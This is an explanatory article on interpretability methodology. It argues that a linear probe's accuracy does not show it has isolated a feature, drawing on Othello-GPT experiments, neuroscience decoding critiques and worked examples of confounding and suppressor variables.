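# Does a probe's accuracy show that it has isolated a feature?

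## What a probe measures and what its accuracy is taken to show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict one property of a neural network's input from the numbers inside the network. The network stays frozen while the probe is trained. The property might be the sentiment of a review, the part of speech of a word or, in a network that processes board-game moves, the colour of the piece on a given square. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, reports that this work first flourished in 2016–2019 and describes later probes that flag hidden, triggered behaviour in language models.

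A probe can predict a property well because the network has a feature for that property, meaning an internal quantity that represents it, or because the probe is using other properties that correlate with it. People tend to conclude from high accuracy that the network has the feature, but accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Activations and linear probes

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, turns each item of its input (a token, such as a word or a game move) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a series of layers. An activation is the vector that the network holds at one layer and one position while it processes an input. Each layer adds something to the vector it receives. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the step at layer $\ell$ as

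$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The attention part (Attn) brings in information from other positions in the sequence, and the MLP part transforms what is already at the position. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays in this sum unless a later layer cancels it, so an activation in the sixth layer still carries traces of the raw input. A probe can succeed by using these traces even if no later layer uses them.

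A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries. When the target variable $y$ (the variable the probe is trained to predict) has two values, the usual choice is logistic regression:

$$P(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight for each entry of $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $w \cdot h + b$ is the probe's score. The function $\sigma$ converts the score into a probability. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that the probe gives high probability to the correct answers. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations. Shifting $h$ along $w$ raises the score, while shifting it at right angles to $w$ leaves the score unchanged. For a target with three values, the probe has three weight vectors and picks the value with the highest score.

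Researchers train the probe on some of the examples and report its accuracy on the rest, the held-out set. This guards against a probe that has only memorised its training examples, but not against one that relies on a property correlated with the target. If the split is random, the correlation holds in both sets, so the probe does equally well on both.

### Othello and Othello-GPT

Much of the argument about probes has focused on the board game Othello, a small artificial case in which a short program can supply the true answer for every example. Two players share an 8 × 8 board, which starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Black moves first. A player places a disc of their own colour on an empty square so that one or more opposing discs lie in an unbroken straight line between it and another disc of the player's colour. The player then flips the enclosed discs to their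 own colour. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. Once placed, a disc stays on its square for the rest of the game, and only its colour can change.

A square is occupied if it appears in the list of moves so far or is one of the four centre squares, which are always full. Determining its colour requires replaying the game and tracking each flip.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on such lists. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. It has eight layers, its activations have 512 entries, and the larger of its two training sets holds 20 million games of random legal moves. Its task was to continue a partial game with a legal move. Nobody gave it a board, the rules, or even the information that there are two players. After training, it ranked an illegal move first only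 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% before training. Memorizing whole games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

Which moves are legal depends on the colours of the discs, so it looks as though the network must keep track of the board somehow. To see whether it does, one can train a probe for each square. There are two obvious ways to label what is on it:

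- **black/white/empty** gives the disc its actual colour;
- **mine/theirs/empty** gives its colour relative to the player about to move. When Black is to move, a black disc is "mine"; when White is to move, the same disc is "theirs".

A disc that stays black for ten turns therefore switches between "mine" and "theirs" every turn. If $c$ is $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, and $p$ is $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is, then "mine" corresponds to $m = c \cdot p = +1$. This is a product, and a linear probe can only form weighted sums, so a probe that can read one labelling may be unable to read the other. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found this in Othello-GPT, where linear probes did poorly on black/white and almost perfectly on mine/theirs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to argue that nobody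 can say whether a network represents a feature linearly without first defining the feature.

### Four claims behind one accuracy figure

Someone who reports that a probe "found" the colour of a square in Othello-GPT may mean any of four things.

The most modest claim is that the colour is decodable, meaning that the activation allows better predictions than some stated baseline. Whether this holds depends on the baseline. Always guessing "empty" is right about 53% of the time on the data of Li and colleagues. A linear probe on a copy of the network with random weights, which has learned nothing about Othello, is right more than 70% of the time, because even a random network passes on some information about which moves occurred. So if the baseline is the constant guess, the state of a square is decodable even from an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects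 this and similar cases. Its title refers to a dead salmon in which a brain scanner appeared to detect social emotions.

A stronger claim is that the model computed the colour, which in Othello means computing the flips. Accuracy is evidence for this only to the extent that it exceeds what one could achieve without computing any flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) finds that the linear black/white probe falls short of that level, while the mine/theirs probe goes well past it. The probe might also do the computing itself, a possibility that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises about the nonlinear probes in the original Othello work, which were small neural networks. A linear probe is too simple to replay a game, but it can still add up clues.

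Calling what a probe detects a "feature" mainly implies that the probe isolates its target, meaning that its score follows the target and does not change with other variables while the target stays the same. Any other variable that may affect the score is a nuisance variable. Confounded decoding occurs when some or all of the accuracy comes from nuisance variables that correlate with the target. For example, *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) reports that some accurate probes for a restaurant review's verdict on the service moved most of the way to the opposite verdict when only the sentence about the food was rewritten.

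Finally, a probe's accuracy may be taken to show that the model uses the variable to produce its output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets correctly. Their probes could read the nesting depth from the activations, with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true depth in the harder versions of the task. Deleting the directions the probes had found did not reduce accuracy in those versions. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy on distant pairs by almost 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link. The deletion result does not establish that the model leaves the depth directions unused, because Sharma and colleagues also found that they help determine where the attention should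 go, and Barez and colleagues point out that a network may hold a spare copy of whatever the experimenter deletes.

The same gap shows up in a full-sized language model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of component directions. They then compared the components that line up best with a truth probe to those to which the model's true-or-false answer is most sensitive. The top 16 on each list had two components in common. That is far more than chance would give, but most of the components that line up best with the probe are not among those that most affect the answer.

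Whether a probe has isolated a feature is a separate question from whether the network computes or uses that feature. Othello-GPT might compute the colour of every square perfectly while a particular probe reads a mixture of several squares. A probe might also isolate a variable that the network never uses afterwards.

### The same problem in neuroscience

Neuroscientists encountered these distinctions earlier because they have long decoded what a person or an animal sees from recordings of brain activity. *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) sorts the evidence under four criteria and illustrates them with an apple. Let $s$ be the apple's ripeness, $n$ its colour, and $r$ the response of some neurons in a subject who looks at it. $H(x)$ is the uncertainty about $x$ (its entropy), and $I(x;y)$ is the amount by which knowing $y$ reduces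 that uncertainty (the mutual information of $x$ and $y$). A vertical bar means "given".

- Sensitivity is $I(s;r)/H(s)$, the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes.
- Specificity is $I(s;r)/H(r)$, the share of the response's own variation that ripeness accounts for.
- Invariance is $1 - I(n;r \mid s)/H(r \mid s)$. It drops below 1 if the response still varies with colour among equally ripe apples.
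- Functionality is causal: later processes get their information about ripeness from $r$, so that, for instance, a change in $r$ changes whether the subject eats the apple.

Pohl and colleagues treat a decoder's accuracy as a measure of sensitivity, which leaves open whether the neurons represent the decoded feature. For example, if an experimenter uses a variety of apple in which red ones tend to be ripe and green ones unripe, neurons that respond only to colour will appear to represent ripeness. The experimenter can detect the mistake by including apples that are green even when ripe.

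For probes, decodability corresponds to sensitivity, isolation is closest to invariance, and use corresponds to functionality. None of the four criteria corresponds directly to the claim that the model computed the variable. To apply the criteria to a network, we need to take $r$ to be the probe's score instead of the whole activation. An activation that held an entire Othello board could not be specific to one square, and there is no reason it should be.

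In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against inferring representation from decoding. They call this inference the "decoder's dictum", which holds that if one can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. Its defenders rely on the simplicity of linear classifiers. A single downstream neuron could take a weighted sum, so the brain can presumably extract any information that a linear classifier can.

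Even simple linear classifiers are "informationally greedy": they use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. In one brain-imaging study, classifiers decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but with only 65% accuracy from V5/MT+, the area that specialises in motion. Most cells in MT+ respond to direction and fewer than half of those in V1 do, so accuracy ranks the two areas in the wrong order for how strongly they represent direction. A later study traced the difference to a bias in the measured responses of the early visual areas, which has little to do with how they encode motion. Failure to decode information doesn't show that it is absent, either. In macaques, brain imaging could not recover the identity of a face from an area whose individual neurons strongly represent it.

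Not all of this carries over to artificial networks. Some of the trouble arises because a brain scan averages over huge numbers of neurons, whereas anyone with access to a transformer can record its activations exactly. A transformer's attention and MLP layers also begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so the argument that the next layer could read the information is stronger for a transformer than for a brain. But the classifier's tendency to use any information that helps separate the classes carries over in full, because it follows from how the classifier learns.

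### Why accuracy cannot settle isolation

One might still hope that a good enough score would rule out confounding. Klein shows in two lines that it would not. Take a target $T$ and a nuisance variable $N$, each either 0 or 1, and compare two scores:

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \quad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

Every input with $T = 1$ gets at least 1 from $s_2$, and every input with $T = 0$ gets at most $\alpha$, which is less than 1. Both scores therefore rank all the positives above all the negatives. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the four possible cases look like this:

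| $T$ | $N$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

With a cut-off of 0.75, both scores classify every case correctly, but only $s_2$ changes when $N$ changes and $T$ does not. Accuracy would not distinguish the two scores even with more data or a test set in which $T$ and $N$ are unrelated, because $s_2$ makes no errors in any of the four cases. By the formulas of Pohl and colleagues, $s_2$ has a sensitivity of 1 and an invariance of 0 however small $\alpha$ is, because $N$ accounts for all the variation in $s_2$ among inputs with the same $T$.

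Even when $\alpha$ is above 1, the probe can still rank almost all pairs correctly. Suppose $\alpha$ is 10, so that the nuisance variable dominates the score. A negative example then outscores a positive one only when the negative has $N = 1$ and the positive has $N = 0$. If $N$ agrees with $T$ in 90% of each class, this happens in one pair out of a hundred ($0.1 \times 0.1$). The AUROC, a common measure of probe quality, is the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative, so it is still 0.99.

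In Othello, $T$ might be the colour of the disc on C3 and $N$ the colour of the disc next to it on D3. A probe for C3 could give D3 half as much weight as C3 and still classify C3 correctly every time.

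## How neighbouring squares reveal the colour of an Othello square

Putting weight on D3 makes a probe for C3 more accurate only if the state of D3 carries information about C3. In Othello it does, for reasons that mostly follow from the rules.

### When a disc cannot have flipped

Suppose a player flips the disc on C3. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, only the disc just placed can cause a flip, so C3 must lie on an unbroken line of discs between that disc and another of the same colour. The squares on either side of C3 on this line are therefore occupied, and they stay occupied until the end of the game because discs never leave their squares.

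Run backwards, this gives a test for discs that have never flipped. Four lines pass through a square: its row, its column and two diagonals. Call a line open if both neighbours on it are occupied, and closed if at least one of them is empty or off the board. If all four lines are closed, the disc still has its original colour, meaning the colour it had when it first appeared on the board. In symbols, let $o_d$ and $o'_d$ be 1 if the two neighbours on line $d$ are occupied and 0 otherwise, and let $F$ be 1 if the disc has ever flipped. Then

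$$F \le 1 - \prod_{d=1}^{4}\left(1 - o_d\,o'_d\right).$$

With four closed lines, the right-hand side is 0, so $F$ must be 0. With one open line, the right-hand side is 1, so a flip is possible but not certain.

The original colour is easy to work out from the list of moves, because Black plays the odd-numbered moves and White the even-numbered ones until a player has no legal move and has to pass.

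### A worked board

Rose (2005), in *Othello*, a strategy book, illustrates the rules with the opening F5, F6, E6, F4, E3, C5. It leaves this position with Black to move (B is black, W is white, and every square outside the table is empty):

| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | · | · | B | · |
| **4** | · | W | B | W |
| **5** | W | W | W | W |
| **6** | · | · | B | W |

Take E6. Its row is closed because D6 is empty, its column because E7 is empty, and its diagonals because D7 and F7 are empty. Black placed a disc there on move 3, so it must still be black. F5 is different. Its neighbours F4 and F6 are both occupied, so its column is open, and White did in fact capture it along that column on move 4. The full list is:

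| Square | Original colour | Open lines | Flips so far | Colour now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | white | none | 0 | white |
| E3 | black | none | 0 | black |
| E6 | black | none | 0 | black |
| F4 | white | none | 0 | white |
| F6 | white | none | 0 | white |
| D4 | white | one diagonal | 0 | white |
| D5 | black | row | 1 | white |
| F5 | black | column | 1 | white |
| E4 | black | row, column | 2 | black |
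| E5 | white | row, column, one diagonal | 4 | white |

D4 has an open line but has never flipped, while E4 and E5 have flipped an even number of times and so show their original colour. Guessing the original colour is therefore correct for eight of the ten discs, including all five with closed lines and three of the five with an open one. This guess doesn't require tracking flips, so a probe that does no better gives no evidence that the network computes them. The test rules out flips for fewer discs as the board fills up, and on a full board it does so only for the corners.

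Every line through a corner runs off the board on at least one side, so a corner disc never flips. A disc elsewhere on the edge can flip only along that edge, because its other three lines run off the board. One empty neighbour along the edge is therefore enough to determine its colour. Corners and edges make up 28 of the 64 squares.

A sample game in Rose's book also shows that a disc can keep its original colour even when it has no empty neighbour on its row. After move 30, the bottom row has black discs on C8 and F8 and white discs on D8 and E8, with nothing on either side. C8 and F8 each have an empty neighbour, so they must have their original colour. D8 and E8 have never flipped either, although they have no empty neighbour on the row and lie between two black discs. E8 was still empty when Black played C8, so there was no unbroken line to F8, and White filled E8 on the next move.

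The test covers only the past. Whether a disc can still flip later is a separate variable, which Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) call stability in *How GPT learns layer by layer*. In the position on the worked board, for example, White could flip E6 by playing E7 if it were White's turn. Du and colleagues looked for stability in Othello-GPT with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few components from a large learned set. The components that tracked stability were mostly in layers 2 to 4. However, these components varied between training runs of the autoencoder, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that they may actually track arrangements of edge and corner discs.

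### Colours add up, but emptiness interacts

The colours of neighbouring discs are evidence of a disc's colour because players capture discs in runs. After a capture, every disc from one end of the line to the other has the same colour, as on C5 to F5 above. A white neighbour therefore tends to raise the odds that a disc is white, and a second white neighbour tends to raise them further. A linear probe can use this directly by giving each neighbour's colour a small weight in its score. The tendency only shows up over many positions, and on the worked board just 11 of the 22 pairs of touching discs match.

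If D7 is empty, E6 is more likely to have its original colour, whichever that was, but no more likely to be black or to be white. Emptiness changes how much weight the original colour deserves, which statisticians call an interaction.

E6 and F5 show why a weighted sum can't handle this. Both were originally black, and most of the discs around each are white. When it is Black's turn, black counts as "mine". If Black now plays C4, flipping D4 and D5, it becomes White's turn and the labels for E6 and F5 each reverse, though neither disc has changed colour.

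| Square | Player to move | Original colour | Most neighbours | All lines closed? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E6 | Black | mine | theirs | yes | mine |
| F5 | Black | mine | theirs | no | theirs |
| E6 | White | theirs | mine | yes | theirs |
| F5 | White | theirs | mine | no | mine |

Let $p$ be the original colour and $n$ the colour of most neighbours, each $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "theirs". Let $c$ be 1 if all lines are closed and 0 otherwise. A linear probe on these three inputs computes the score $ap + gn + kc + b$ and answers "mine" when the score is positive. The two rows with Black to move differ only in $c$, and the answer has to change from "theirs" to "mine" as $c$ goes from 0 to 1, so $k$ must be positive. The two rows with White to move require the opposite change, so $k$ must be negative. Therefore, no choice of weights gets all four rows right. If the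 probe also receives the product $pc$ as an input, the score $p + 2n + 2pc$ gets all four right.

A linear probe can therefore use this interaction only if the network has already computed something like $pc$ and stored it in the activation. The inputs for that computation are available early. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* traces emptiness to the first layer, where attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) pass on information about which squares have already appeared in the move list. The MLP layers can then compute products or approximations to them. The empty-neighbour cue is also one suggested reason why, in a smaller Othello model, a probe trained only on occupied squares did worse than one also trained on empty squares.

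The two sorts of evidence depend on different rules, so changing the rules can separate them. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trains transformers on several variants of the game. In one, a capture flips only the outermost two discs of the run. A flipped disc still needs two occupied neighbours, so the test for closed lines still works, but long runs no longer end up in a single colour. In another variant, captured discs are removed. An empty square may then have held a disc earlier, so it no longer shows that a line has always been closed. The test is also unnecessary in this variant, because the discs that remain have never changed colour.

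### Overlapping vectors in a 6 × 6 model

The angles between different probes' vectors may show whether the probes pick up any of this. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

One replication of Othello-GPT uses a 6 × 6 board. The model has eight layers and activations of 256 entries, and its top prediction is a legal move 99.97% of the time. For each square, subtracting the probe's "mine" weights from its "theirs" weights gives a theirs-minus-mine vector. These vectors overlap for squares on the same row, column or diagonal, where captures tend to produce matching colours.

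A disc on the corner square A1 can never be captured, so it keeps its original colour, and a probe for A1 does not need information about its diagonal neighbour, B2. Yet the probe vectors for A1 and B2 overlap, and the two squares often hold the same colour. The vector that the network adds when someone plays B2 overlaps instead with the vectors for squares that the move might capture, which can never include A1. So the overlap between the two probes matches the squares' tendency to share a colour and cannot simply come from the vectors for the moves.

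Overlap also appears at the network's output. To score a possible move, the network compares its final activation with an output vector for that move. The output vector for A1 overlaps strongly with the probe directions for "A1 is empty", "B2 is theirs" and "C3 is mine". Together these describe a position where A1 is legal because it captures B2 along the diagonal, though A1 can also be legal because of captures along other lines.

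Each neuron in an MLP layer takes a weighted sum of the activation and, when the sum is high enough, adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream. One neuron in the 6 × 6 model responds when F2 is empty, F3 is theirs and F4 is mine, and it then promotes F2 as a move. Because the directions for neighbouring squares overlap, it also pushes the activation towards "E3 is theirs" and "D4 is mine", although those two squares play no part in the capture. A probe for E3 would then register a change that came from F3 and F4. This may be why board probes lose accuracy in the later layers of that model, though the explanation is inferred from the shape of the weights, not from a separate test.

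### Why overlap fits two explanations

The overlap between the vectors could come from either the classifier or the network, so it does not prove that the probes are confounded.

Suppose the network stores the colours of C3 and D3 along perpendicular directions $u_C$ and $u_D$ of length 1, and each trained probe borrows from the other square:

$$w_C = u_C + \alpha u_D, \qquad w_D = u_D + \alpha u_C.$$

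The cosine similarity of the two probe vectors is $2\alpha/(1+\alpha^2)$, which is 0.8 if each probe gives the other square half the weight of its own. The probe vectors would look the same if the network stored the two colours along directions with a cosine similarity of 0.8 and each probe followed the stored direction. The C3 score would still change with D3, but because the stored directions overlap, not because the probe mixes the two colours.

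A network might well store correlated features so that they overlap, because when two squares usually agree, the overlap mostly reinforces the right answer. The features identified in the 6 × 6 model need at most 163 of its 256 dimensions, so they could fit without overlapping, but the model may contain other features that nobody has found.

The angle between two probes does not show whether they isolate their squares, either. If the directions that store C3 and D3 have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and the activations vary only along those directions, probes that isolate the two squares must have a cosine similarity of −0.8. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the probes can also share a component that cancels an unrelated disturbance. They can then have a positive cosine similarity and still isolate their squares.

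A control can separate the two explanations to some extent. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe on the full-sized Othello-GPT that has to share its parameters between squares. Each square gets a vector of 52 numbers, each of the three states (mine, theirs, empty) gets a vector of two, and the probe still reads the board with 99% accuracy. They then asked how much of the variation in similarity between square vectors one can predict from the squares' distances in rows and columns. They did the same for two controls:

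| Probe trained on | Share of variation predicted ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's activations | 0.54 |
| Real boards, encoded as sums of random vectors | 0.24 |
| Boards with independent random colours | 0.03 |

The random encoding assigns an unrelated vector to each combination of square and state, so it contains no map of the board. The probe's square vectors still partly line up with the board. This almost disappears when the colours are independent, so most of it must come from correlations between squares in real games. The rise from 0.24 to 0.54 suggests that something in Othello-GPT's own activations also contributes, so both explanations seem to be partly right. However, the figures describe the square vectors of this special probe, which has only 52 numbers for 64 squares and so has to share more between squares than 64 separate linear probes would.

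Chawla and colleagues made a less direct comparison by training each network on two games at once and fitting separate probes for each game. Matching probe vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between Othello and the variant that flips only the outermost discs, and about 0.67 between Othello and the variant that deletes discs. This difference could arise because the vectors absorb each game's correlations, or because the network stores the boards of very different games in different ways.

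### A board computed by local rules

There is good evidence that Othello-GPT does not work out its squares one at a time, which would make the overlap less surprising. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* analyses a single neuron in layer 1 (counting from 0). The neuron responds when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" together. The four squares lie on one line, so this is a rough rule for a capture starting from A4.

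In 13 of 50 games, B4 or C4 did not end up as "theirs" after the move to A4. In six of the 13, one of the two squares was empty, and the neuron did not fire. When B4 is the empty square, a neuron in layer 0 suppresses it, using information that three attention heads carry forward from earlier moves. So the network combines a move with the occupancy of nearby squares, which a linear probe on the raw move list could not do. In the other seven games, both squares were occupied but at least one was still "mine". The neuron fired anyway and pushed the reading in the wrong direction. Later components corrected the error, but not until layer 3 or 4 in six of the seven games.

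A probe for C4 in layer 1 may therefore be reading a guess based on A4 and B4, in which case any errors would come from that guess rather than from the probe.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argue in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that the whole computation looks like this, with many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board and are often but not always right. They found 610 neurons that almost perfectly detect sets of patterns that make a move legal. In layers 4 to 6, neurons tied to a single move cover about 75% of the 1,036 possible patterns. The architecture makes some such shortcut likely, because replaying a game takes up to 60 sequential steps and Othello-GPT has only eight layers. A comment under the post adds that a layer cannot use its own finished boards from earlier moves, so any information it takes from those moves is only partly computed.

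Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They fitted small decision trees that predict a neuron's activity from the state of the board, the last move and the discs it flipped. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well ($R^2$ above 0.7), which leaves more than half of the layer without a simple rule. To check that the rules matter, the researchers switched off the neurons matched to one pattern. The probability of the corresponding move fell by 0.057 on average when that pattern made it legal, and by 0.031 when a different pattern did, so the effect was larger for the matched pattern but not limited to it.

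These counts mostly concern the step from the board to the legal moves. The evidence about the flips themselves is weaker. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) matched neurons to explicit flip rules, such as "one disc between the new disc and C2 has to flip", then replaced the activity of all other neurons with their averages. The result was no better than averaging out every neuron, except in later layers, where many neurons remained active. Maar treats this as mild evidence against the local-rule account, but notes that the test covered one specific set of rules and may have contained a bug.

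Maar also found that attention seems to copy forward the colour that each disc had after earlier moves, with more weight on recent moves and on moves that flipped the disc. In 82% of cases, this rough description matched the colour that the attention layers wrote. So the network starts from earlier estimates of a square's colour as well as its original colour, and those estimates contain errors.

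"A separate feature for each square" can mean that each square has its own direction along which one can read its colour. The local rules allow this, since many overlapping rules can together give the right answer for every square. The phrase can also mean that the network computes each square separately, but the neuron that shifts B4, C4 and D4 together is evidence against that. Neurons like it also give neighbouring squares some of the same errors, so a probe for one square may find information in its neighbours' directions that is missing from its own.

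## Why a trained classifier puts weight on other variables

Training a probe does not favour weights that respond only to the target. The weights that best predict the target also depend on which variables correlate with it, whether the network stores these variables and the target along overlapping directions, and the noise in the activation. A model with a single nuisance variable can show this dependence.

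### An activation with two variables and noise

Let the target $T$ and the nuisance variable $N$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, both values equally likely, and suppose that the activation is

$$x = Tu + Nv + \varepsilon.$$

The network stores $T$ along the direction $u$ and $N$ along $v$. The noise $\varepsilon$ is everything else in the activation. It has mean zero, is unrelated to $T$ and $N$, and has a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which gives how much it varies along each direction. The correlation $r$ between $T$ and $N$ is here the share of examples in which they agree minus the share in which they disagree. If they agree 90% of the time, $r$ is 0.8.

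The easiest probe to analyse is a least-squares probe, which minimises the average squared difference between its score and $T$. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give its weights as $\Sigma_x^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}[x,T]$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the whole activation. In the model above this works out, up to an overall scale, to

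$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(u + \kappa v), \qquad \kappa = \frac{r - (1-r^2)\,a}{1 + (1-r^2)\,b}, \qquad a = u^\top\Sigma^{-1}v, \quad b = v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v.$$

The probe points along $u$ if $T$ and $N$ are uncorrelated ($r = 0$), their directions do not overlap ($a = 0$) and the noise is equally strong in every direction. If any of these conditions fails, the probe's direction can differ from $u$. Logistic regression gives somewhat different weights, but they depend on the same three factors.

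### A correlated variable that raises accuracy

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is a noisy reading of the target, $x_1 = T + n$, where $n$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The second is the nuisance variable without noise, $x_2 = N$. $T$ and $N$ agree in 90% of the training examples.

A probe that uses only $x_1$ outputs $+1$ when $x_1$ is positive. It is correct unless the noise flips the sign of $x_1$, so its accuracy is $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. A probe that outputs $N$ is correct 90% of the time. The nuisance variable therefore predicts the target better than $x_1$, the activation's noisy measurement of the target.

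The best rule combines the two. A reading of $x_1$ multiplies the odds that $T = +1$ by $e^{2x_1}$, and seeing $N = +1$ multiplies them by 9, because $0.9/0.1 = 9$. Adding the logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{P(T=+1 \mid x)}{P(T=-1 \mid x)} = 2x_1 + (\ln 9)\,x_2 \approx 2x_1 + 2.20\,x_2.$$

This has the form of a logistic probe, so with enough data logistic regression will find these weights. It gives $N$ slightly more weight than $x_1$, the reading of $T$. After we divide the weights by 2, the probe outputs "$+1$" when $x_1 + 1.10N$ is positive. If $T$ and $N$ are both $+1$, only noise below $-2.10$ can cause an error. If $T$ is $+1$ and $N$ is $-1$, the sum is $n - 0.10$, so the probe is right only when the noise exceeds 0.10.

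| Test examples | Reading of $T$ alone | Best combined rule |
|---|---|---|
| $T$ and $N$ agree 90% of the time, as in training | 84.1% | 93.0% |
| Only those where $T$ and $N$ agree | 84.1% | 98.2% |
| Only those where $T$ and $N$ disagree | 84.1% | 46.1% |
| $T$ and $N$ unrelated | 84.1% | 72.1% |

On an ordinary held-out set, the confounded probe is almost nine percentage points more accurate. No other rule predicts $T$ better as long as the correlation holds. Problems arise only when someone treats the probe's accuracy as a measure of how well the activation represents $T$, or uses the probe on data with a different correlation.

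The weights also depend on the loss function. A least-squares probe trained on the same data gives $N$ 2.22 times the weight of $x_1$, about twice the ratio from logistic regression. Its accuracy is still 91.1% overall, but only 11% where $T$ and $N$ disagree.

### A variable that only cancels noise

A variable can also get a large weight without carrying any information about the target. Let the activation be

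$$x_1 = T + n, \qquad x_2 = n.$$

The second entry contains only the noise from the first. A probe that reads $x_2$ alone is right half the time, and one that reads $x_1$ alone is right 84.1% of the time, as before. But $x_1 - x_2 = T$, so a probe with weights $(1, -1)$ is always right. Statisticians call a variable like $x_2$ a suppressor.

Haufe and colleagues use the same example for brain recordings, with a heartbeat as the noise that both channels pick up. They also construct a two-channel case where the best linear classifier gives the suppressor twice the weight of the channel that carries the signal. The suppressor has the same average in both classes, and its correlation with the class label is only 0.04. Using both channels raises the correlation between the score and the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

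The best probe can also give zero weight to a variable that contains $T$. This happens when $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$ with extra noise added, because $x_2$ then adds no information about $T$ beyond what $x_1$ provides.

A probe can put weight on other variables and still isolate its target. In the suppressor example, the probe with weights $(1, -1)$ isolates $T$ perfectly, since its score doesn't change with $n$. The probe that uses only $x_1$ puts no weight on the other variable, but its score changes with $n$. Weight on another variable may indicate confounding, or it may remove a disturbance, and the weights alone don't show which.

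### Weight vectors and activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish between a filter, which is the set of weights that extracts a signal, and an activation pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each entry. For a probe with weights $w$ and score $s = w \cdot x$, the pattern is

$$A = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(s)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}[x, s]}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}.$$

In the suppressor example, the score equals $T$, which varies with $x_1$ but not with $x_2$. The filter is $(1, -1)$ and the pattern is $(1, 0)$, so the correction removes the suppressor.

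To test this, Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 data sets of 64-channel recordings in which they knew the true pattern. Each data set contained a weak signal, a much stronger distractor and further noise. The weights of an ordinary logistic classifier correlated with the true pattern at only 0.44. Penalising large weights raised the correlation to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty. Converting the weights to activation patterns raised it to between 0.96 and 0.99 for all of the classifiers.

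The correction does not remove confounding. For a least-squares probe, the pattern is proportional to $\mathrm{Cov}[x, T]$, which is $(1, 0.8)$ in the example where $T$ and $N$ agree 90% of the time. The second entry of $x$ contains only $N$, yet it appears in the pattern almost as strongly as the reading of $T$. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that if two processes are correlated, the pattern for one will also show the other.

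When the target has two values, $\mathrm{Cov}[x, T]$ points in the same direction as the difference between the two classes' average activations. Researchers often use this difference of means as a probe because it only requires computing two averages. In language models, it can point in a very different direction from a trained probe's weights. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the two for 150 probes in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The activation pattern and the difference of means had a median cosine similarity of 0.99. The median similarity between the probe's weights and the pattern was only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen.

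Part of the gap may come from directions in which the activations hardly vary. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, break a regression probe into its weights along the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions whose values are uncorrelated across the data. With $n$ examples and a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, the weight along one component is

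$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}.$$

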